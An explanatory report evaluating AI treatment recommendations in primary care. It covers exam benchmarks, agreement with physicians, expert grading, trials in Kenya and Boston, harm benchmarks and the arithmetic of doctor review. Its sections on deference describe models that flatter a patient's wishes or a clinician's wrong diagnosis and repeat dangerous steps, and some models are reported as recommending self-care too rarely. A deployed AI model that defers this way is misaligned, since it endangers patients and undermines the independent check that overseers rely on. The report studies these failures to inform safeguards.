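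People who use automated insulin systems are also unusual patients. Most of them, or their parents, chose the device, and they were trained to count carbohydrates, treat low blood sugar and take manual control. Automation also saves them a lot of work. A patient who needs one tablet a day has much less to gain, and might reasonably ask why a doctor couldn't spend five minutes choosing it.

Home blood pressure treatment would be a useful test because it shares some of these features. A patient could measure her own pressure, see a single target and let software adjust the dose within fixed limits. However, she would still have to wait weeks to see the result of each dose change, and the software could not detect from the cuff readings that her ankles had swollen.

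## How reliable are AI treatment choices, and how do they fail?

For routine complaints, some AI systems now write treatment plans that experts grade about as highly as physicians' plans. However, these systems still leave out necessary care and sometimes recommend something dangerous. There is also little evidence on whether patients end up healthier. How reliable a system looks depends partly on how it is tested. Researchers mainly use exam questions, agreement with physicians, blinded grading by experts, and patient outcomes. Patient outcomes matter most but are the hardest to measure.

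### Exam questions

Language models have done well on medical exams for years. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, but calls such scores a poor proxy for safety. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one right answer, while the bus driver's doctor has to find out about the bus route first and then choose from more than one reasonable drug.

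*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which Bean and colleagues measured how much the supplied facts matter, using 1,298 members of the public. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they read a complete description, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem in a chat. People with a chatbot did no better than a control group without one. All three models are now old, but newer models also depend on the facts they are given.

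Many tests also focus on diagnosis, but a correct diagnosis is weak evidence of a good plan. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) evaluates a system called Doctorina on primary care cases. In 23 of 149 cases, its first diagnosis was right but its plan for tests or treatment fell short of "good". In another 14, the diagnosis was wrong but the plans for both tests and treatment were good. The correlation between a right diagnosis and the treatment score was only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match.

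In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test with 254 synthetic cases, GPT-5 got the diagnosis right in 86.6% of cases and the treatment in 37.6%. It usually answered without asking the patient anything. A system that averaged about 12 exchanges per case scored 91.3% for diagnosis and 54.5% for treatment. GPT-5's treatment score may be low partly because it asked so little.

### Agreement with physicians

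Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI and a physician make the same choice. It is easy to measure because medical records already contain the physicians' choices, but scoring an AI this way assumes those choices were right. If both prescribe an antibiotic for a cold, which antibiotics can't cure, the AI's mistake counts as a success. The AI also loses credit for a better choice, such as when it flags a possible kidney infection that the physician missed.

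Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and physicians choose it for 80 of them. An AI that copied the physicians exactly would have 100% concordance with them and choose the best treatment for the same 80 patients. An AI that chose the best treatment for 90 patients would have to differ from the physicians on at least ten, so its concordance could be at most 90%.

Doctors and AI systems sometimes fail on the same patients. The Doctorina evaluation also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 in August 2026. In eight of the 150 cases, all five systems got the first diagnosis wrong, and in seven of those eight, every physician did too.

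Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, cites agreement with clinicians as evidence that its AI is reliable. In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) examined 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with Doctronic's AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. The AI's first-listed diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its plan matched in 99.2%. All the authors own equity in the company.

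There may be an innocent reason why agreement is more common on treatment than on diagnosis. Different diagnoses can call for the same treatment, or may just be different words for the same condition. A physician reviewed the 97 pairs of notes whose first diagnoses didn't match and found that 36 had the same diagnosis, such as "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis" (a sore throat caused by a virus).

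The other explanations for the agreement are less reassuring. The AI's plans often covered several diagnoses at once, with a drug for each "if confirmed", and such a plan overlaps with almost anything a clinician might do. The test was also lenient, since plans only had to be compatible and likely to lead to similar results. A GPT-4 model judged whether they were, and it rated the clinical similarity of the two notes at only 6.1 out of 10 on average. The clinicians also received the AI's note before they saw the patient, so some of the agreement may come from them following the AI.

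Three of the examples that Hayat and colleagues publish show how the scoring worked.

| Patient's problem | AI's first diagnosis and plan | Clinician's diagnosis and plan | Plans counted as matching? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sore throat, upset stomach and headache | Viral infection; test for strep, antibiotic only if the test confirms it | Strep throat; treat for strep | Yes |
| Pain in the side soon after treatment for a urinary infection | Kidney stones; urine tests, blood tests and scans | "Flank pain"; ibuprofen and wait | No |
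| Trouble swallowing after ten years of acid reflux | Reflux, possibly with a narrowed gullet; endoscopy, other tests, perhaps more omeprazole | Reflux with a narrowed gullet; endoscopy, omeprazole every day | No |

The reviewing physician preferred the AI's note on the patient with pain in her side, so in this case a better choice counted as a failure. For the sore throat, the clinician's written plan was to go over the "plan of care from intake". That was apparently the AI's own plan, so the two were almost certain to agree. The verdict on the swallowing problem is hard to understand, because both plans included an endoscopy and the same drug.

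Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". On its website, though, Doctronic presents the result under the heading "99% Accuracy".

Concordance was much lower in a study of 461 urgent-care visits cited by Hayat and colleagues, in which recommendations from K Health's AI agreed with the physicians' in 56.8% of cases. Yet expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal more often than the physicians' (77.1% against 67.1%). UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* notes that there can be more than one reasonable approach, so an AI and a physician may disagree without either being wrong, as with the bus driver's first drug.

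### Blinded grading by experts

In blinded grading, experts judge treatment plans without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote them, so an AI plan that improves on the physician's can score higher. But the experts judge only what the plan says, and they can be wrong about what would have happened to the patient.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used this method at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE, Google's medical AI, up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.

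A supervising physician watched every chat live through screen sharing. The supervisors were told to stop a chat if someone was in immediate danger, if AMIE distressed the patient, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. They never stopped a chat, but they spoke up three times, to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE when it referred to a past operation as a future one.

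A hundred chats without a stop is encouraging, but it can't rule out a fairly common problem. If 3% of such chats warranted a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would still be

(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and the patients knew that someone was watching.

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. For the 98 patients who kept their appointment, panels of three physicians graded AMIE's plan and the doctor's plan in a common format. The panels found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison favoured the doctors, who had AMIE's transcript and could also examine patients and read their medical records, which AMIE could not do.

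With 98 patients, though, finding no significant difference doesn't show that the plans were equally safe. The blinding was also imperfect. The graders guessed who had written what in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

Patients' general attitudes towards AI, measured by questionnaire, were more favourable after the chat than before it and stayed that way after they saw the doctor. The change was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that doesn't show how large it was. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy, yet most would be happy to use it again. They had agreed to try a chatbot in return for $25 or $50, so other patients may well be harder to persuade.

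Other expert grading gives mixed results. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), primary care physicians' management plans scored 90.0% and those of an AI called AI co-clinician scored 81.7%, but each group had only 30 telehealth visits, so the gap could be due to chance. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compares AI and clinician answers to questions from people with diabetes. The AI's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 for quality and the clinicians' averaged 3.58, but graders flagged major safety concerns equally often, in three of 432 ratings for each.

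### What happens to patients

Very few studies randomly assign real patients to care with or without a language model. Chen and colleagues reviewed 4,609 studies up to late 2025 and found only 19 randomised trials with real-world data, according to Sivanathan and colleagues.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported one of the largest such trials in 2026, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult. This tool ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and advised on diagnosis and treatment as the officer filled in the patient's record.

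Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably reversed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics; at one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group. The interval includes zero difference, so the trial doesn't show that the AI helped, though a modest benefit remains possible.

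Yet when experts graded the records, the odds that the written treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher in the AI group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with that improvement, but the better plans did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

Such a benefit is hard to show in primary care, where most patients recover anyway. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measuring something the AI clearly affects, such as the quality of a plan, and something that matters more but that many other factors also influence, such as mortality. The Kenyan officers could also ignore the AI, so their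 patients' results don't measure the quality of its choices alone.

### How often the advice could cause harm

A good average score can hide a few terrible recommendations, so some researchers count potential harms directly. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases based on real requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm).

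The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools between April and June 2026. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

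More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. To rank systems, Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. One part of the score is

recall = weight of the appropriate actions the AI recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

Suppose a patient needs one vital test (weight 24) and four minor measures (weight 1 each). An answer that lists the four minor measures but omits the test includes four of the five needed actions, yet its weighted recall is 4/28, or 14%.

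These rates probably overstate the danger in everyday care. A doctor had found each case difficult enough to send to a specialist, and the grading often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Models released since June may also do better. But the rates are high enough to matter if a patient follows such advice without anyone checking it.

An AI can also follow guidelines almost perfectly and still give harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the Kenyan clinics were already using an AI. Its guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases but contained an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8%. Both can be true because an answer may combine a sound plan with one bad drug. Sivanathan and colleagues report that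 inappropriate medication was the most common kind of harmful advice.

An AI can also be too cautious. If it sends everyone to a clinic, it will miss few emergencies but waste a lot of people's time. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares language models with physicians on whether patients should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive medical resources such as tests. Most models did about as well as the physicians on the basic cases, but several recommended self-care much less often.

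Benchmarks of this size often rely on another AI for grading. This can work well when the grader has a detailed checklist. For example, the NOHARM grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other. AI grading can fail badly without a checklist, and *No-Harm-Jury* cites work by Nasser in which different language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores.

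### Six ways to go wrong

The most basic failure is deciding without an important fact. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells an AI that she has had a headache since yesterday but doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The AI doesn't ask, and suggests a tension headache or migraine and routine follow-up. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite Auger and Scott's test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Given a fifth of the information, models indicated that they couldn't yet decide in only 13.8% of cases, compared with 5.2% when given a complete history.

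Old information can be just as misleading. If the bus driver's last kidney test is three years old, an ACE inhibitor may look safer for her than it is. The usual safeguard is a list of facts the system must have, each with a maximum age, and a rule that sends the case to a clinician if one is missing. Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough, and in one benchmark it lowered accuracy by as much as 11.3%. A fixed, systematic interview worked better in a randomised study with 13,917 people, also cited by Sivanathan and colleagues.

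Language models also invent facts. In the review of Kenyan records, this happened in 3.4% of cases, most often because the AI misread an abbreviation or got a drug name wrong. A doctor may write "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and an AI that reads it as multiple sclerosis could recommend a powerful drug for a disease the patient doesn't have. Software can compare each diagnosis and drug with the patient's record, and a restricted drug list can block drugs that don't exist or are too risky for an AI to prescribe. An interaction check catches dangerous combinations, but only with drugs listed in the record.

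Patients may also differ from those in the training data. A child's fever is much more likely to be malaria in parts of Kenya than in Boston, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on data from rich countries may be poorly suited to poorer ones. They therefore instructed their system to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines. Another safeguard is to exclude groups on which the system hasn't been tested. A pregnant woman with high blood pressure, for instance, should go straight to a clinician, since ACE inhibitors can harm the fetus. Clinics can also monitor results separately for each group. Even small differences can matter. Every model Wu and colleagues tested did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

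An AI may pursue the wrong goal even if it has all the facts. Language models learn to produce likely text and answers that people prefer, and neither goal reflects how much worse some mistakes are than others. Let p be the chance that a headache comes from a brain bleed, M the harm of missing it, and S the harm of an unnecessary scan. The patient should have the scan if

p × M > S

If p is 2% and a missed bleed is 200 times as bad as a needless scan, the left side is four times the right, even though migraine is far more likely. Developers can write an escalation rule that always sends a patient with a sudden, severe headache to a human. A dosing system rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target has a similar problem, since it may keep raising the dose while the bus driver gets dizzy at the wheel. Developers can limit the harm by capping the dose.

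Software updates can change a system that has already passed its tests. Brodeur and colleagues moved AMIE to a faster model halfway through their study. They expected minimal loss of quality, but the study wasn't designed to compare the two models. Suppose the old version of a system always checked for kidney disease before suggesting ibuprofen, and the new version sometimes doesn't. Few clinics would notice at first. Developers can rerun a fixed set of test cases before each update and keep the old version ready. Logs should record which version made each recommendation so that clinics can find affected patients later.

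The last failure is deference to the user. One of the NOHARM cases concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and recommended another infusion with precautions. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in that answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that models also repeated harmful next steps that a clinician had suggested. It proposes running the model several times and keeping only the steps that appear in most of the answers. This would have removed every repetition of the most dangerous steps, those that could cause death, in 10 of 21 models. The other models repeated some of those steps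 too consistently for this method to remove them.

People can also manipulate an AI system. Brodeur and colleagues note that patients who know they are being watched are probably less likely to try.

Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, but dose caps, interaction checks and restricted drug lists only check what the AI recommends. A second AI can look for omissions. Wu and colleagues found that such reviews reduced potential harm if the final reviewer was a strong model, and that they worked better with models from different companies than with one model checking itself. A clinic can also search its logs for missed care, such as patients who started a blood pressure drug six weeks ago and have had no follow-up reading.

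## Does a doctor's review catch the AI's errors?

Doctors who review an AI's treatment choices catch some of its mistakes, but they also reject some of its good choices, so review adds errors as well as removing them. This matters because the case for having a doctor approve each AI-chosen treatment depends largely on the doctor catching the AI's mistakes.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of the AI's choices that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor catches and corrects, and f the share of the AI's correct choices that the doctor replaces with a wrong one. The error rate after review is

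e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors the doctor misses, and the second is the errors the doctor adds. Suppose the doctor catches 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct choices. For every 1,000 prescriptions, this gives:

| AI's error rate | Errors the doctor misses | Errors the doctor adds | Error rate after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40 | 27 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | 4.85% |
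| 2% | 8 | 29.4 | 3.74% |

The same doctor clearly helps with the worst AI, makes almost no difference with the middle one and nearly doubles the error rate of the best. Review reduces errors only if the doctor corrects more than they introduce, which means e × c must be greater than (1 − e) × f. With these values, the AI must be wrong more than about 4.8% of the time for review to help.

These values of c and f are illustrative, and the formula counts every error equally. If two of the AI's 20 errors at the 2% rate would have killed someone, and the doctor catches both while swapping 29 good drugs for slightly worse ones, most people would want the doctor's review. The formula also needs a strict definition of f, because a doctor who gives the bus driver a different first-line drug because of her route has overridden the AI without making an error.

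In practice c and f probably rise and fall together. A suspicious doctor changes a lot of prescriptions, both good and bad. If a doctor approves everything, c and f are both zero and the error rate doesn't change.

### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

No trial discussed here measured c and f for doctors approving a queue of AI prescriptions. The closest evidence comes from trials where doctors worked through written cases with an AI's help.

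In the first well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases, and access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores. GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians, with or without access to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test why physicians using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

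A sister trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), concerned treatment more directly. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do next for five patients, receiving new information as each case went on. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher after statistical adjustment. They also wrote more, and longer answers tended to score higher; adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Graders gave credit for good ideas but deducted nothing for bad ones, which is a serious limitation for judging safety. In a separate rating, 7.7% of the responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it had the potential for severe harm.

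In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem of doctors not knowing how to use the tool. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse the case independently, list where its diagnoses matched the doctor's and where they differed, and criticise both sets. Of the seventy clinicians who took part, some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first.

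The most useful numbers for the formula come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answers with links to its sources and could change their own.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
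| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, patient care | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

(The last figure for AI alone follows from Chanda and colleagues' counts of who was right before and after.)

AI usually helped the doctors, but the doctors did not improve on the AI in any of these studies. In the patient care trial and in Everett and colleagues' trial, the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone was small enough to be chance. In the dermatology study, the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions (e = 12.5%). The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (c ≈ 34%). They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right (f ≈ 10%), mostly because they kept their own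 wrong answer. The final error rate was 17.4%, higher than the 12.5% the AI would have had alone.

The doctors answered exam-style questions, which gave them no facts that the AI lacked. In a clinic, c would probably be higher for a doctor who talks to the patient, but not for one who sees only the AI's summary.

The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in many fields, which found that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that, in the same review, the combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because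 a better AI makes fewer errors for the reviewer to fix and more good choices that the reviewer might wrongly change.

How much AI helps also depends on the doctor. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among doctors who weren't stroke specialists. Any gain among expert specialists was too small to distinguish from chance. The doctors who gain most from an AI are probably also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

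### When the advice is wrong

Doctors' average scores can improve with an AI's help even if they follow its bad advice, as long as the AI is usually right. Researchers therefore have to include wrong advice deliberately to measure how often doctors follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether 44 physicians in Pakistan would catch an AI's errors. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

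Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. This difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group still received good advice in three cases. If scores in those three cases were unaffected, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

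The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad AI advice is worse than none. Another experiment, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic task, wrong AI advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI.

Doctors can miss an AI's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The bias long predates chatbots. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. It also cites a study in which faulty alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors. Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers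 rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the supposed AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Chanda and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to resist bad advice when its sources didn't seem to support it. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported the AI. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may just have been more convincing to begin with. Still, doctors thought a source supported the AI in 15 of the 17 cases where they gave up a correct answer, even though most people would suggest source links as a way to make an AI easier to check.

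### In the clinic

In the Kenyan trial described earlier, the AI checked the clinical officers' records and marked them green, yellow or red. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 AI outputs with red alerts.

The panel judged 91.8% of this advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel judged that the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

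So the bigger problem in these clinics seems to have been that clinicians ignored good advice, whereas the experiments with planted errors raise the concern that they will follow bad advice uncritically. This may help explain why the trial found no clear reduction in treatment failures. The median visit lasted 11 minutes, and an officer who had already decided what to do, perhaps with a full waiting room, had reasons to press on that a panel reading the record afterwards didn't have. Some of the advice may also have been safe and appropriate but unnecessary.

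Clinicians elsewhere don't always accept the AI's first suggestion. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports on a larger set of records, covering 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time and one that wasn't on its list about 16% of the time. But nobody independently established whether the clinician or the AI was right, so these figures could reflect careful or careless review.

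### When the doctor steers the AI

A doctor's review is supposed to give the patient two independent opinions. If the doctor tells the AI what she thinks before it answers, the AI may just repeat her opinion.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model first analysed a case alone. It was then given the case again with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and told to do its own analysis anyway.

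When the models saw an expert clinician's reasoning, their lists of possible diagnoses included the right one 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain surely came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. When the clinician had missed the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning setting on high had no drop.

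The models also picked up dangerous plans. The misleading clinician proposed steps that independent clinicians had graded by how much harm they could do. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could cause death at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro on high repeated 11%. (Both models have successors now, which may behave differently.)

A further test measured whether the models changed their diagnosis when a clinician disagreed. When GPT-4o was right and the clinician made a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis, it switched to the clinician's diagnosis 97% of the time. It also switched every time the clinician was right, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was correct. GPT-5's reasoning versions abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but they also accepted a correction only 26–28% of the time.

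Suppose the bus driver's doctor types, "58-year-old woman, tired and short of breath, probably anxiety, planning to start an SSRI. Thoughts?" (SSRIs are a common type of antidepressant.) If the model agrees, the doctor will feel more confident, and the record will show that an AI checked the plan. But a model like GPT-4o would quite likely have agreed with a different plan too.

When Lopez and colleagues added a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly did. All three kept the benefit of expert input. But the added sentence didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. The filter described in the previous section, which keeps only the steps that recur in most runs, has a drawback too, because it discarded about a fifth of the helpful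 steps.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Doctors in trials have time that doctors in clinics often lack. In the patient care trial, physicians with GPT-4 spent over 13 minutes on each case, almost two minutes more than those without it. A doctor who approves sixty prescriptions an hour has one minute for each, and almost everything is hard to verify in that time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

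Warnings add to clinicians' workload, and when they interrupt often but seldom matter, clinicians learn to dismiss them unread, which is called alert fatigue. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and 79% agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk. Yet ten of the 11 people they interviewed preferred alerts that they could opt in to. That would reduce interruptions, but clinicians could miss an important warning by choosing not to look at it. These findings are opinions about mock-ups and don't show how clinicians perform.

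*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", a related problem with AI agents in general. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to each one.

Good software makes this worse, because errors become rare. At an error rate of 2%, the doctor who reviews sixty prescriptions an hour would see about one error an hour. In the Pakistani trial, the group that received flawed advice had planted errors in half of its cases, so the trial provides little evidence about doctors' attention when errors are rare. If rarity cut the share of errors caught from 60% to 30%, with f still at 3%, review would raise the error rate from 2% to 4.3%.

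Over years, doctors who mostly approve an AI's prescriptions may also lose the skill that review depends on, because they write few of their own. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that as a system does more by itself, its operators get less practice and are worse prepared when it fails.

The best-known medical evidence on whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills is a colonoscopy study that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4%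 to 22.4%. If this drop reflects a real loss of skill, it is large enough to mean that doctors missed growths.

Critics doubted that the study showed AI use had weakened the doctors' skills. It was observational, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The workload had also changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors could explain some of the fall in detection. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Perhaps the doctors had only got used to waiting for the AI to mark growths, a habit they might drop within weeks of working without it. Finding growths on a screen is also very different from choosing a drug, so the study gives reason to measure prescribers' skills over time but is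 little evidence of whether those skills would decline.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Patients trust doctors more when the doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. This order also seems sensible psychologically, since a doctor who has committed to an answer can't anchor on the AI's. But it didn't improve scores in Everett and colleagues' trial. Clinicians who answered first scored 82% overall and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for the patient, those who answered first did significantly worse, by 8.9 points.

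Having clinicians judge first is still worth pursuing, for two reasons. First, the AI in that trial was better than the clinicians, so anything that made them rely on it would tend to raise their scores. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, and the trial didn't plant any errors. Second, the clinicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the AI, and those answers influenced its output. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

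Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer doesn't reliably protect doctors from its errors either. Every doctor in the dermatology study did this, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

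A sensible compromise would be for the doctor and the AI to each record an answer before seeing the other's, and then compare the two. Lopez and colleagues recommend half of this for models that agree too readily, which is to get the model's answer before sharing one's own.

### Giving reasons

Some systems, including the one in the Chinese blood pressure trial, prompt doctors to explain why they rejected the advice. Disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing, whether or not the software is right.

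Asking doctors for a reason both when they agree with the AI and when they override it would remove that imbalance. The doctor might have to name the fact in the record that best supports amlodipine, or one that would rule it out. Mitchell and colleagues propose "friction" of this kind at important points. But none of the trials above required doctors to justify agreeing, and doctors could respond by pasting in a stock reason such as "consistent with guideline".

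Another remedy is to have the AI explain its reasons, but the results are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown visual explanations, which didn't remove the effect. In the dermatology study, links to sources may have made wrong answers more persuasive. Reasons help doctors who have the time and knowledge to check them, but may simply reassure other doctors.

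### Sending only the doubtful cases

A clinic could instead have doctors review fewer prescriptions more carefully. For example, if 50 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, the software might flag 100 as doubtful, including 30 of the 50. A doctor reviews only those 100 and, as before, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct prescriptions. The software fails to flag 20 errors, and the doctor misses 12 and adds about two, so the final error rate is 3.4%. Reviewing all 1,000 gave a rate of 4.85% and took ten times as many reviews. The doctor would also have more time for each case, and nearly a third of the cases would contain an error. Both changes should raise c.

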